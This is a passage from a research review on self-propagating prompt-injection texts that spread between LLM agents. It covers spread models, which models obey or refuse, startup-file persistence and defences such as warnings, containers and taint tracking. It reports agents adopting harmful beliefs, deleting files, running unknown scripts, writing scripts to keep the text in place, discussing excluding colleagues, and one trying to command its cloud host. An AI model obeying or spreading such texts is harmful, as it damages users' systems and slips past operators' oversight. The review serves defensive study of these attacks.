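The projection assumes that a carrying agent is equally likely to meet any other agent. Real agents probably meet the same few others repeatedly. In a closed group of six, the text can spread from the first carrying agent to at most five others, whatever its success rate. Further spread then depends mostly on connections between groups, which may be few. Papadopoulos and colleagues found low adoption when the first carrying agent could reach only one other, which had to relay the text to the rest. An agent that belongs to many channels could increase the spread by carrying the text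 into many groups.

In the projection, every agent also runs the same model. In a mathematical account of how unsafe behaviour spreads between agents, Wu and colleagues describe how to drop that assumption. They replace the single reproduction number with a table that lists, for each pair of models, how many new carriers running the second model each carrier running the first produces. The overall reproduction number is the table's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the number of carriers grows each generation once the proportions of the different models among carriers have settled.

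Suppose half of the agents use Minimax-M2.5 and half use Kimi-K2.5, each has five contacts, and success depends only on the model receiving the text. If the two kinds mix evenly, each carrying agent produces an average of 2.1 new carriers among the Minimax agents and 1.0 among the Kimi agents, for an overall number of 3.1. If the two kinds never meet, the overall number is 4.2, because the text can spread among the Minimax agents alone. A resistant majority would therefore not stop the spread if the susceptible agents mostly talked to each other.

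The assumption that the success rate stays constant from hop to hop is most doubtful for direct messages, because the text gets weaker as models rewrite it. Direct messages had an average success rate of 74% per hop, compared with 86% for web pages and 96% for skills. If each agent contacts five others, a 74% rate still gives a reproduction number of 3.7, and the text would keep spreading until the rate fell below 20%. The chains were at most five hops long, too short to show whether the rate would fall that far.

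How long an agent carries the text may matter more than any of this. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites Kephart and White's classic result that a computer virus persists only above a threshold set by the rates of contact and cure. In Wu and colleagues' version, c in the formula covers all the contacts an agent has before it recovers or someone cleans it. With five contacts and a 5% chance of removal per cycle, an agent would have 100 contacts on average, though many would be with agents that already had the text. The 4.2 and 2.0 cover only one cycle, so they are not full reproduction numbers in this sense. The choice of model barely affects the long-run result at 5% removal because, with so many chances to pass the text on, even a 40% success rate is more than enough to keep it spreading.

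Wu and colleagues warn against reading a reproduction number directly from a test of one step. In their test, models took prohibited actions in at most 5% of ordinary tasks, but in 40% to 95% of tasks they took over from a model that had already started taking such actions. They treat this as a measure of how readily agents adopt unsafe behaviour, and say that contact and recovery rates still have to be measured in working systems. AgentWorm goes further, because its agents did pass the text on, but its contact and removal rates are still guesses.

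The success rates also apply only to agents with OpenClaw's default settings. When Zhang and colleagues ran the agents' tools in an isolated container, which discarded changes to the startup file at the end of the session, the success rate fell to zero. At that rate, more contacts between agents would not spread the instructions.

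## What makes AI readers obey or refuse, and what stops the spread?

An agent is most likely to obey a self-perpetuating instruction if it has nothing else to do, sees no harm in the payload and finds the text in its startup file. Obedience also varies greatly between models, and the more capable models aren't always the ones that refuse. In one experiment, a short warning in the agents' own instructions stopped nearly all the spread. Limits on what an agent can write or load should be more dependable, but they make the agent less useful, and few operators seem to have adopted them.

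Most of the evidence on obedience comes from *Mind Viruses*. Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model, usually Kimi K2.5, propose candidate texts. They tested how well each one spread, and the model then used the results to improve the best ones. Claude models refused to write or improve the texts. The process favours texts that work on the models tested, mainly Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

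### A coding team and a chain of pairs

The six agents on the coding team shared a workspace, a queue of programming tasks and a private messaging system. One agent started with the text in its instructions and could only send messages. After 30 turns, the software told the other five that it was about to erase their contexts and gave each a last chance to record what mattered to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read each agent's memory file and scored it from 0 to 3. An agent that merely retold a story about whales got a 1. Only a 3, which required the file to argue clearly for the idea, counted as adoption.

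This test shows whether agents adopted the payload. The first agent to carry the text stayed in contact throughout and did much of the persuading, so the test can't show whether the text could have kept spreading without that agent.

The chain removed that help. Two agents, each on its own isolated computer, had ten turns each to exchange messages. The software then erased their contexts, leaving only their files. Each clean agent began with an empty memory file and a startup file that by default contained OpenClaw's standard guidance. After the meeting, a judging model read the clean agent's files and counted a success if they contained both the payload and instructions likely to make the next instance spread it. Agents that now carried the text then met other clean agents. If the payload was a belief, the researchers also asked the agents questions designed to bring it out.

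Papadopoulos and colleagues ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop, so the share of meetings that passed the text on estimates the chance of passing it on in one meeting. For the best texts, this rate dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed fairly steady.

### Harmful payloads and harmless ones

The coding team received four kinds of belief: two mostly benign (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems) and two clearly harmful (the dominance of one country and of AI over people). The benign beliefs generally spread more easily. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 took up AI welfare but not AI dominance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rejected AI dominance, but DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash all adopted it in some trials.

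Adopting the belief led some Gemini agents to stop programming, write scripts to keep the text in place and discuss how to exclude colleagues who hadn't joined. More serious actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials, an agent tried to send a command to the cloud service that hosted it.

The researchers also tested payloads in the chain that were meant to trigger an action. One left an advertisement for a made-up cryptocurrency in a file, one secretly altered how the agent's programming tools labelled files, one deleted files from a user's home folder, and one ran an installation script from an unknown source. The breeding process produced texts that spread each of these four payloads on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A fifth payload, which stole secrets, never spread on Haiku and had only some success on Gemini.

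Harm reduces a text's spread mainly when the model recognises the harm. The text that had agents delete files described the deletion as tidying up, and Haiku complied, although it would not pass on any of the harmful beliefs in the chain. Some agents saved the text about the installation script but read the script before deciding whether to run it, so the text spread more often than the script ran.

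The agents sometimes noticed the persuasion. In one exchange, a Haiku agent said in advance that it would refuse anything deceptive. It then read the text, remarked on its pressure tactics, and saved it anyway because the request affected only its own files. The agent treated copying the note as a small favour and didn't consider what would happen if every later reader did the same.

Many of the bred texts also had an odd, mystical style, with talk of consciousness, resonance and surviving memory loss. This style seems to come mostly from the model that wrote them. Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 96% of the texts the model wrote from scratch and 99% of those that did well in breeding. Language about resonance appeared in 29% and 22%, respectively.

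The style may still help a little. When the researchers removed it, texts with harmful beliefs spread less on average, but texts containing requests for action showed no consistent change. In two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B, the researchers also strengthened a pattern of internal activity associated with the style, and the models contacted other agents more often. But the pattern might partly represent the request to spread an idea rather than the style, since the texts used to find it may have contained a more forceful version of that request.

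### Why a capable model may still comply

The models' general ability didn't predict how well they resisted in the chain. When the payloads asked for actions, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, even though it had rejected AI dominance in the coding team. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused completely. Even when the researchers put the text in its startup file, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but less so when its startup file gave it no character or purpose.

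Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated self-replication as a reason to refuse, whatever the payload. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried to breed texts with harmless payloads specifically for Sonnet, but failed. A model that refuses self-replicating texts doesn't need to work out what the payload would do, so it can stop a harmless-looking text that a check of the payload alone might miss.

The comparison isn't equally fair to every model, because the researchers bred the action texts on Haiku 4.5. Models other than Sonnet, which had its own breeding runs, might have resisted only because the texts didn't suit them. All four researchers also had ties to Anthropic, which develops Claude, so it would be useful for an outside group to repeat the comparison.

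According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6, a newer model, was better at resisting direct prompt injection. This doesn't settle whether the model would save a friendly message from another agent and pass it on.

### Why the startup file matters so much

Most agents that accepted a text in the chain put it in their startup file, but 12% put it somewhere else. Papadopoulos and colleagues tracked both groups through their next meetings. The table shows the outcomes as percentages of those meetings, along with the results for the first agent, whose startup file contained only the text.

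| Where the carrying agent kept the text | Spread to the new agent | Failed because of the carrying agent | Failed because of the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup file, first agent | 61 | 1 | 38 |
| Startup file, later agents | 55 | 23 | 22 |
| Another file | 17 | 68 | 14 |

The gap between 55% and 17% comes mainly from agents that never mentioned the text. Agents with the text in their startup file made a real attempt to spread it in about 77% of meetings, and 71% of those attempts succeeded. Agents with the text in another file made a real attempt in only 31% of meetings, and 55% of those attempts succeeded. If they had tried as often as the first group, with the same success rate, they would have spread the text in about 42% of meetings.

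The software loads the startup file as part of the agent's own instructions. An instance has to open any other file itself, and may then treat the contents as information rather than instructions.

The experiment didn't assign agents to the two groups at random, though. An agent that chose to keep the text out of its startup file may already have been reluctant, and may have saved a weaker version. Some of the gap could reflect that reluctance rather than where the agent saved the text.

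In Zha and Wang's tests, models obeyed a text more often when the software inserted it into the user's part of the prompt, as with a scheduled task list, than when it went into the system part, where startup files usually go. This does not contradict *Mind Viruses*, which compares a text that loads automatically with one that the agent has to find, because both of Zha and Wang's texts reached the model automatically. Zha and Wang describe compliance only as "high" or "lower", so the size of their effect is unknown.

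### Busy agents and crowded networks

Agents with tasks to do spread the texts less than idle ones did, mostly because the tasks distracted them. An agent carrying a text would start up, find an unfinished project in its files and spend the meeting on that project. One agent explicitly decided to keep the advertisement for the cryptocurrency, then asked its new partner about the next step in a book-tracking app and never mentioned the advertisement.

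An empty startup file made agents more susceptible, but a strong personality didn't necessarily protect them. An agent playing a pirate ran the installation script and saved the text while staying in character.

Agents became more suspicious when the software told them they were meeting through a social network. Papadopoulos and colleagues went further and built a private imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They filled it with posts from six agents that had spent a long time talking there. In each trial, the newest post contained the text, and a clean agent browsed the site. If the agent saved the text, the software erased the agent's context, moved the site forward two hours and ran the agent again to see whether it would post a version that could persuade others.

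No text spread past the first agent by words alone, despite extensive breeding on Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Some posts persuaded a first agent, but when that agent wrote its own post, it mixed the instructions with ideas from the rest of the site, and the result was too vague to work on the next reader. Even a harmless text about welcoming newcomers failed this way.

The researchers had more success when they let a program do part of the copying. They altered the installation script so that running it replaced the agent's startup file. The agent then only had to persuade others to run the script, not reproduce the text. They tested only one hop, which succeeded in about 60% of trials with Gemini 3 Flash and 5% with GPT-5.4, but failed with Haiku.

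The imitation network may have made spread harder in one respect. When an agent woke again, it often recognised the same few names and may have seen little point in repeating the message to them. But every new agent was guaranteed to come across the text, which wouldn't be true on a busy public network. The researchers also searched real Moltbook posts and found no clear case of sustained spread there either.

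### A warning about texts that ask to be passed on

The most effective defence in *Mind Viruses* was a paragraph at the end of the agent's startup file. It contained a warning that some ideas try to spread themselves, and an instruction to refuse any request to both do something and pass the request to the next agent. The researchers used the first version they generated, without tuning it. The paragraph stopped all four texts that contained requests for action.

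They then tried to breed texts that could get past it. Over 15 generations they tested more than 150 texts on Haiku 4.5, and the model that rewrote the texts could read how each attempt had failed. None spread beyond one hop. Usually the first carrying agent couldn't persuade any other agent. Occasionally a warned agent carried out the payload but refused to pass the text on.

One text got through the first hop about 5% of the time. It was much less direct about spreading, which suggests that the warning is hard to evade, because making an upkeep clause vague enough to escape recognition also gives the next agent less reason to copy the text. Sometimes the warned agent persuaded the carrying agent to delete the text.

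This is strong evidence, but only for one model and one way of making texts. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that a text might first get the model to disregard its instructions, including the warning. Their breeding process rarely produces subtle texts, but they cite other work in which one agent shifts another's preferences through apparently unrelated conversation. A warning about explicit requests might not help against that.

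The warning could also make agents refuse legitimate requests, such as a manager's instruction to run the tests before every change and tell the other agents to do the same. The experiment measured how far the texts spread, but not how often warned agents would refuse such requests.

Written warnings did much less in AgentWorm. Zhang and colleagues took three sets of rules from public advice for OpenClaw users and tested them on four models. Without rules, the attack succeeded in 65% of trials. General advice to be careful reduced that to 55%, and adding a rule to treat outside content as data reduced it to 53%. A further rule against changing startup files at the request of messages, web pages or skills still left the success rate at 37%. Skills remained the most successful route, at 50%.

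None of these rules told the agent to refuse a text because it contained instructions to spread it. That may explain part of the difference from *Mind Viruses*, but the models and routes differed too, and neither study tested the other's warning. Zhang and colleagues also read the agents' reasoning and found another weakness. Once the text was in the startup file, side by side with the protective rule, the model treated the rule and the attacker's steps as equally authoritative and tended to follow whichever was more specific.

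Papadopoulos and colleagues call the danger real but currently limited. A new text takes many trials to develop and may fail on another model. An attacker who can already reach one agent on a shared computer may not need to persuade the others. But they expect the method to become more attractive if companies use many specialised agents, because the agent with the most valuable permissions may be reachable only through several others.

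They also say their agents had unusually favourable conditions for spread. The agents began with almost nothing in their files, could edit their own startup instructions and had long conversations with few interruptions. In the chain, messages from other agents also arrived in the user's part of the prompt, though labelled with the sender's name. A model that has learned to obey users might have given those messages too much weight.

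### What developers tell their models

Developers try to prevent this confusion by teaching models whose instructions count. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives instructions from OpenAI, developers and users different levels of authority. Quoted text, tool results and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. An instance that opens the note about the five files should therefore treat the request to copy it as information, even if an earlier instance of the same model wrote the note.

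If the software inserts the note into the developer's message, however, the note has that message's authority under the *Model Spec*. An attacker's line in a startup file could then look exactly like a line from the developer, unless the software marks it as untrusted.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, has a similar rule. Claude should take instructions from Anthropic, from the businesses that build on its models and from users. If an email or web page contains an instruction, Claude should take note of it but needn't obey it. The same goes for instructions from another AI agent, unless that agent is directing Claude's work.

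That exception matters when one instance of Claude directs others. The directing instance has the role of a business or user towards its subordinates, while their reports back to it count only as information. A self-perpetuating text could therefore carry more authority in the directing instance's instructions than in a subordinate's report. The subordinates could still refuse a harmful request.

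These rules depend on who gave an instruction, not on whether it asks to be copied. For example, a user can legitimately ask an agent to put a licence in every project. So the rules alone don't explain why Sonnet 4.6 rejected a text in its own startup file, where an operator's instructions would normally be. The model seems to have also learned to object to texts that spread themselves.

OpenAI says its public models don't yet fully match the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic says much the same about Claude and its constitution. In separate work on ranking instructions by source, OpenAI trained models on conflicts between such instructions and found that the models became better at resisting prompt injections in tool results.

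### Defences that don't rely on the model

Zhang and colleagues also tested two controls that come with OpenClaw. One restricts the commands an agent can run, and the other is the isolated container that reduced AgentWorm's success rate to zero. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each stage of the attack succeeded.

| Control | Text saved in startup file | Payload ran | Text passed on |
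|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 71 | 76 |
| Restricted commands | 75 | 0 | 70 |
| Isolated container | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restricting commands stopped the payloads but hardly affected the spread, because OpenClaw edits files through a separate function. The container stopped both, but it discards every change to the startup file, so an agent couldn't improve its own instructions from one session to the next.

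Despite these results, Zhang and colleagues found no sign that people use the container. In April 2026 they collected 104 OpenClaw configuration files from public repositories and could read 82 of them. None enabled the container, and only three restricted commands. But 51 required authentication from anyone connecting to the agent, so many of these users had thought about security. Authentication doesn't help when a legitimate user's agent reads a harmful message.

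People who publish their configurations may not be typical of OpenClaw users, and only 14 of the files came from active deployments. Even so, the absence of the container is striking. The public templates that new users copy don't help much. Of 393 startup files, 55% had no security instructions at all, and almost none told the agent to protect its own configuration from other agents. Zhang and colleagues say in one place that fewer than five did, and in another that none did.

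Inconvenience probably explains some of this. One user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands before switching to a less strict setting. Another found that permanently approving one harmless command had also approved the program that runs every other command.

Scanning new skills for dangerous code is less disruptive, but easier to evade. The adapted AgentWorm texts all passed Hermes Agent's scanner, which didn't detect the instruction to spread because it was written in ordinary language.

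A narrower measure is to make only the startup file read-only. Agents could still keep notes, but a person would have to approve changes to their standing instructions. If texts in other files spread in only 17% of meetings, an agent that carries one and meets five others would pass it to 0.85 new agents on average, compared with 2.75 from the startup file. That would be just low enough for the spread to die out. However, the 17% comes from agents that may have been reluctant anyway, and a text that stays in a file for months could have many more than five chances to spread.

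Protecting the startup file also leaves other routes open, such as the agent's memory and the documents it shares. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an agent that kept a self-perpetuating text in its memory and added it to documents it wrote in later conversations. An outside server then expanded the addition into a standard version. People want agents to remember things and share documents, so an operator can't simply discard everything the agent writes.

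### Keeping track of where a text came from

Zha and Wang propose a defence that follows outside text through the system. When an agent reads a web page or message from an untrusted source, the software marks its context as contaminated. Anything the agent then writes gets a label, which stays with the file across sessions. The main rule is:

Tainted(f) ∧ R(f) ∧ HighCap ⇒ deny

The software blocks a read when file f has this label (Tainted(f)), its contents are about to reach a model (R(f)), and the model could then do something risky, such as run commands or send messages (HighCap). If an agent copies a self-perpetuating instruction from a web page into its notes, a later instance can't load those notes while it can still spread them. An ordinary program can still check the file for errors, as long as it doesn't show the contents to the model.

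Three other measures cover cases that this rule would miss or make impractical. Startup files are read-only. Long-term memory accepts only entries that come from permitted sources, follow a fixed format, and have limited authority and an expiry date. Software outside the model decides which entries qualify. After reading an untrusted message for the first time, an agent can still summarise or analyse it, but needs approval before doing anything risky.

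Zha and Wang prove that these measures together prevent an attacker's text from completing the full sequence of being written, read and acted on. The proof assumes that the software catches every relevant read and action, never loses a label, and starts with a correct list of trusted files. It also assumes that the model can't remove labels itself. These conditions are hard to meet when an agent can run arbitrary programs on its own computer.

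In tests on one agent framework, the defence blocked every attack that Zha and Wang had demonstrated. They say normal work continued, but they don't give success rates or measure how much the checks slowed the agent. The slowdown could be considerable, because agents spend much of their time reading outside text. For example, an assistant that has just read an email from a stranger would need approval to answer it. Zha and Wang also accept that structured memory is less expressive than free-form notes.

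Labels also wouldn't catch every self-perpetuating instruction. If an instance working only with trusted files decided to write "copy this note into every workspace", the note would contain nothing from outside. The restrictions on long-term memory might block it, but it could still be saved in an ordinary project file without a label.

### Why cleaning one agent at a time fails

Deleting the text from an agent's files leaves the agent as susceptible as before, because its model, settings and neighbours haven't changed. If each meeting with an agent that carries the text has a 55% chance of passing it back, a cleaned agent has only about a 9% chance of staying clean after three meetings. When an operator cleans a team one agent at a time, the first agent may pick up the text again before the last one is cleaned.

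Zhang and colleagues' projection for OpenClaw includes this kind of reinfection. It implies that the text eventually disappears only if people clean at least this share of carrying agents in every cycle:

γ = cs / (1 + cs)

With the assumed five contacts per cycle and the average success rate of 63%, people would have to clean about 76% of the agents carrying the text each cycle to stop the spread. That is why the text stayed in circulation in the projection even when people cleaned half of them.

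Making the agents harder to persuade also helps. The highest success rate of any bred text against the warning on Haiku 4.5 was 5%, and at that rate the required share falls to 20%. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different experiments, but it shows why an operator should add the warning or protect the startup files before letting cleaned agents talk again.

Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that, without some form of immunity, operators would have to simultaneously reset most of the agents carrying the text. They would also have to clean any shared files, web pages or skills that could reintroduce it. They would probably need to disconnect the agents first, which could stop a company's work for as long as the search for copies takes.

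## Does the message survive repeated copying?

A text can keep spreading after it has lost its original message. In some lineages in *Mind Viruses*, agents continued persuading other agents to save the text and pass it on while the belief it contained faded. The parts that get a text copied tend to outlast the rest, unless readers copy the whole text word for word.

### Lineages that lost their belief

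Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the chain of pairs for ten hops to see how beliefs changed along it, and measured spread and belief separately. An agent stayed in the run if its files contained material that the next instance would probably pass on, even if the original belief was gone. The researchers let each of these agents look through its files before testing it for the belief. In one question, a user wanted advice on shutting down an old fleet of AI agents. A judging model scored each answer 0 for no sign of the belief, 1 for a mild version and 2 for a clear one.

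The chain began with texts bred for the coding team. Those about AI dominance and German dominance failed at the first hop, and those about whales rarely lasted more than a few. The texts about AI welfare, American dominance and Chinese dominance lasted all ten hops, but the agents carrying them scored low on the belief questions, and the scores tended to fall from hop to hop.

The researchers then bred new texts in two-hop chains, rewarding both spread and belief. Some of these texts kept their belief scores mostly intact for ten hops, but many that had done well during breeding lost theirs in the longer chains. A slow loss hardly shows after two hops, so the breeding couldn't filter these texts out. The share of meetings in which a text was passed on did not fall when its belief score did.

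### Merging and retelling

Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for the drift. One is that the text merged with instructions the agents already had. Many clean agents, especially those running Claude Haiku 4.5, were reluctant to overwrite the OpenClaw guidance in their startup file, so they added the new text to it, and later instances read both.

In one lineage, an early message contained the claim that people have the authority to set goals but AI is better at deciding how to reach them. By a late hop, the claim that AI is better had disappeared. The agent at that hop introduced itself as resourceful and direct, qualities that came from the OpenClaw file. It said it was maintaining a protocol until people gave it something to do, and offered to write monitoring scripts.

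The other reason is that some agents passed the text on in their own words, usually condensing it and often shifting it towards something they could more easily accept. One text about AI welfare began by asking each agent to write down its position on AI rights and to invite the next agent to do the same. Later messages left out the position on rights but still included an invitation, which was now to join a chain of minds that each treat the next as real. A text about American dominance began with the claim that agents depend on American technology. In one of the later copies, this had become a reminder that they depend on the stability of Linux.

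Other experiments suggest that such changes tend in particular directions. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts passed along chains of models. These properties moved towards particular values, called attractors, which depended partly on the model and its instructions. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes similar convergence in earlier work where models repeatedly rewrote code to make it more readable. A pull towards what the model would normally write could explain why these messages became milder, although a belief in one country's dominance isn't the same as toxicity.

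A person reading the copied messages might not notice the changes. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) had people read either original texts or versions that had been through 100 AI retellings. It concludes that repeated retelling filters information in ways that readers may miss or even prefer.

Stricter instructions reduce the distortion. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models repeatedly translate texts between English and French or Thai. Errors built up, but less so when the prompt restricted how far the model could depart from the text or when the researchers made its output less random. Someone who writes a self-perpetuating text usually can't control the randomness of another person's agent, but can ask for an exact copy.

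Some of the bred texts whose belief survived also contained instructions to copy at least part of the text verbatim, and Papadopoulos and colleagues compare them to quines. Gemini 3 Flash often followed instructions to replace its whole startup file with a long text, which kept the text from being merged with other content or retold. Haiku was less likely to do this, so the texts that worked on it had it create extra files instead, which agents also shared word for word.

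Asking for an exact copy doesn't guarantee one, and AgentWorm's text still lost force over successive direct messages.

### How long can the message be?

A longer message has more places where copying can go wrong. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out what this meant for the first self-copying molecules, which had no means of correcting errors. Beyond a certain length, errors would destroy the information faster than copying could preserve it. The same reasoning gives a rough limit for texts:

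I = R(1 − u)ᴸ

I is the average number of intact copies that one intact copy produces, R is the reproduction number, u is the chance that copying damages any given word, and L is the number of words.

Suppose each copy of a text leads to two new ones, and copying damages 0.2% of words. An intact 500-word text then produces an average of 2 × 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.735, intact copies, so the intact version dies out. A 50-word clause telling readers to preserve and spread the text produces about 1.81 and persists. At about 346 words, each intact copy just replaces itself, so this is the length limit. Each doubling of the number of new copies per copy adds another 346 words to the limit, while halving the error rate doubles it.

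Suppose the 500-word text consists of that upkeep clause and a 450-word payload, and the clause works even if the payload is damaged. If the text starts with one carrier, the tenth generation would have about 376 carriers with a working upkeep clause, but the expected number with the whole text intact would be 0.05. The text would be spreading fast, but its original message would almost certainly be gone, much as in the ten-hop runs.

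An error rate of this size is plausible for people. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) studied Facebook status updates that users copied and pasted between 2009 and 2011. One 35-word update about health care changed in 11% of copies. If every word were equally likely to change, that would be about 0.3% per word. But many of the changes were harmless, such as replacing "the rest of the day" with "the next 24 hours".

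Eigen's threshold compares the original with its altered versions, not with the number 1. According to *Quasispecies Made Simple*, altered versions take over above a certain error rate, and the original either disappears or survives only because some altered versions change back into it. *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox* derives the threshold by assuming one best sequence, a fixed chance of error per unit and too few reverse changes to matter. None of these assumptions fits language models well.

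A model may copy a text exactly or retell all of it, so errors cluster in some copies. If each carrier led to two new ones, and agents copied the text exactly 80% of the time and completely rewrote it otherwise, each intact copy would produce an average of 1.6 intact copies, whether the text had 50 words or 5,000. Errors are also unevenly spread within a text. A model that objects to the payload may soften it but leave the clause about preserving the text unchanged. On Facebook, where most people pasted the text, four-word sequences from the middle of an update appeared in 70% of its other versions, compared with 59% for the opening words and 50% for the closing ones.

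A text also has no single best version, because the next model will understand many different wordings. Similarly, *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* treats RNA sequences as equally fit if they fold into the same structure, so a molecule can keep working after its sequence changes. A model can also repair a text by filling in an obvious missing step.

Finally, the error rate depends on the instructions in the text. In biology, accurate copying needs specialised machinery, but encoding that machinery makes the sequence longer, and a longer sequence needs even more accurate copying. *Hypercycle* describes this as Eigen's paradox. The problem largely doesn't apply to texts, because language models can already copy, so a short request for an exact copy can protect hundreds of words.

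### Altered copies that spread better

Some changes to a text help it spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran their four action texts (the cryptocurrency advertisement, the altered file labels, the file deletion and the installation script) through 20 hops, with 20 meetings at each hop. Between hops, the software emptied the memory file and deleted everything else except the startup file. These resets made the texts easier to compare, but they were very artificial. They removed unfinished work that might have distracted the agents, and they prevented a text from surviving outside the startup file.

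All four texts reached the twentieth hop. To measure how much a text had changed, the researchers calculated the share of its 6-grams, or runs of six consecutive words, that also appeared in the original. Adding material lowers this score, but cutting material hardly affects it.

The cryptocurrency and installation texts accumulated changes. The installation text settled at a low score, with only part of the original left. Copies of the cryptocurrency text split into two groups, one completely different from the original and one that gradually diverged from it. Changes also appeared in the other two texts but soon disappeared, and most of the surviving copies were identical to the originals.

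The researchers then sorted the survivors into strains and tested each strain in 50 new meetings. They left out the text about file labels because it had only one strain, which had barely changed. Some strains of the cryptocurrency and installation texts spread better than the originals. One successful change credited the text to a particular agent, and another added a growing list of the agents that had passed it on. Others softened an order or explained why each agent should decide for itself whether to continue. Models wrote these changes, so it isn't surprising that some made the text more persuasive to other models.

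Fifty meetings is a small sample. If the original succeeded in about half of its meetings, a strain's success rate would have to be about 20 percentage points higher to stand out clearly from chance. Testing several strains also makes it more likely that one will do well by luck. The new meetings are still better evidence than survival in the long run, because with only 20 meetings per hop a strain could become common by chance. But the new meetings covered a single hop, so they don't show whether the improved strains would keep their advantage.

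Some copies of the cryptocurrency text had acquired a section that allowed later agents to change the text or abandon it. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the section could have helped the lineage by encouraging more variation. The section would also make the original message harder to preserve.

Similar selection took place among the phrases that urged Facebook users to copy status updates. Adamic and colleagues compared versions of the same updates and found that those with the phrase "paste if you agree" were 2.84 times as common, on average, as those without it. Some versions included a prediction that most people wouldn't copy the text but an admirable minority would. These averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 overall.

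The formula appeared in 144 of the updates. In 102 of these, the person who introduced it had already used it in another update or had a friend who had, so an upkeep clause can apparently move from one message to another. But popular versions of an update produced altered copies just as often as unpopular ones, and the updates did not converge on a single best wording.

### What selection leaves alone

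Hintze tested the effect of selection more directly with very small language models that recite a program for training their successors. The programs carried extra content, and Hintze controlled which parts of it affected a model's chances of having successors.

One lineage carried a short story that the program never used. Selection favoured models that copied their program accurately and efficiently. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282, and its meaning drifted steadily from the original. Another lineage carried 100 facts, written as questions and answers. After 300 steps, 26 of those lines had changed, and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly.

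In a further lineage, selection acted only on a table of 64 letters that controlled a player in a game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The program deliberately varied the table from one model to the next, and the score rose from 0.475 to a perfect 1 in 107 steps. Meanwhile, parts of the program that did the copying got worse. An early change doubled the computation needed for a copy in two out of three models, and selection didn't remove it because the amount of computation didn't count.

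If this carries over to self-perpetuating texts, a payload will drift like the story unless it helps persuade readers to copy the text. It may also shrink. A shorter program takes less work to copy, so programs that lost parts of the story had a small advantage. The biologist Sol Spiegelman saw an extreme case in the 1960s, when viral RNA supplied with everything it needed for copying shrank from 4,500 units to 218 in 74 generations. On Facebook, slightly shorter versions of an update also did a little better, though very short ones did not.

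Selection can also make copying more accurate. Hintze started a population of 100 with a model that recited its program exactly in only 5.5% of attempts, and gave every model the same computing budget. After 16 generations, the average was 92%. In a different design, models passed on their weights, which a line of code altered slightly. Twelve populations ended up with that line disabled, so their copies were perfect and they stopped evolving.

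A request for verbatim copying involves the same trade-off, because it protects the message but rules out improvements like those in the cryptocurrency text. But Hintze's models recite bytes from memory and make random slips, while an agent rewrites a text with some understanding of it, so the models' drift rates are a poor guide to how fast a payload would change among agents.

### Copied or rebuilt?

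Two similar texts needn't have a common ancestor. The anthropologist Dan Sperber used this point against the theory of memes, which treats ideas and habits as replicators that spread between people much as genes pass from parent to child. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he argued that a causal chain can link very similar items without any of them inheriting its form from the one before.

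*Comments on "An objection to the memetic approach of culture"* (2010), a blog post that defends memes, quotes Sperber's three conditions for true replication. The original must cause the copy, the copy must resemble the original in the relevant respects, and the process that makes the copy must get the information that makes the two similar from the original.

Sperber illustrates the last condition with drawings. People who see a five-pointed star can reproduce it well from memory, but do badly with a random scribble. According to Sperber, they recognise the star, which prompts them to draw the one they already know rather than copy the shape they saw.

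The mystical style of the texts in *Mind Viruses* seems to be an example of this. To compare bred texts with new ones, Papadopoulos and colleagues had Kimi K2.5 write ten new texts for each belief or action. They also tried a reworded prompt that didn't mention erased contexts or call the startup file by its usual name, SOUL.md, since both might encourage talk of consciousness and survival. The table gives the percentage of texts that contained each theme.

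| Theme | New texts, reworded prompt | New texts, original prompt | Bred texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, echoes and mirrors | 23 | 29 | 22 |
| Protocols and order | 99 | 85 | 93 |
| Consciousness and persistence | 53 | 96 | 99 |
| Invented technical language | 75 | 36 | 45 |
| Agents as "nodes" to align | 85 | 86 | 79 |
| A coming convergence or unity | 45 | 50 | 14 |

The new texts had no parent to inherit a style from, yet most of the themes were about as common in them as in the bred texts. So when a bred text mentions protocols or nodes, that is poor evidence that it inherited them, because Kimi would probably have written about them anyway. The drop from 96% to 53% for consciousness and persistence suggests that some of the style also came from the prompt.

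Convergence was the only theme that became much rarer after breeding. It may have made texts less effective, or it may have declined by chance, since each round in the chain kept only a few texts as parents. The other themes weren't essential either, because some texts still spread well when the researchers bred them from scratch and told Kimi to avoid the style.

Most of the other models the researchers tried had the same habits. Five of the six models compared, including Kimi, put protocols in at least 86% of their texts. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 27%, and mentioned consciousness or persistence in only 1%. This makes Llama useful for testing Sperber's last condition. If a mystical text passed through a chain of Llama agents and kept its style, the style would almost certainly have come from the text rather than from Llama's own habits.

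The blog post's objection is that people do copy the star, from the first one they ever saw. By that reasoning, Kimi copied the mystical style from its training data. This may well be true, but it would mean that Kimi did not copy the style from the text it had just read.

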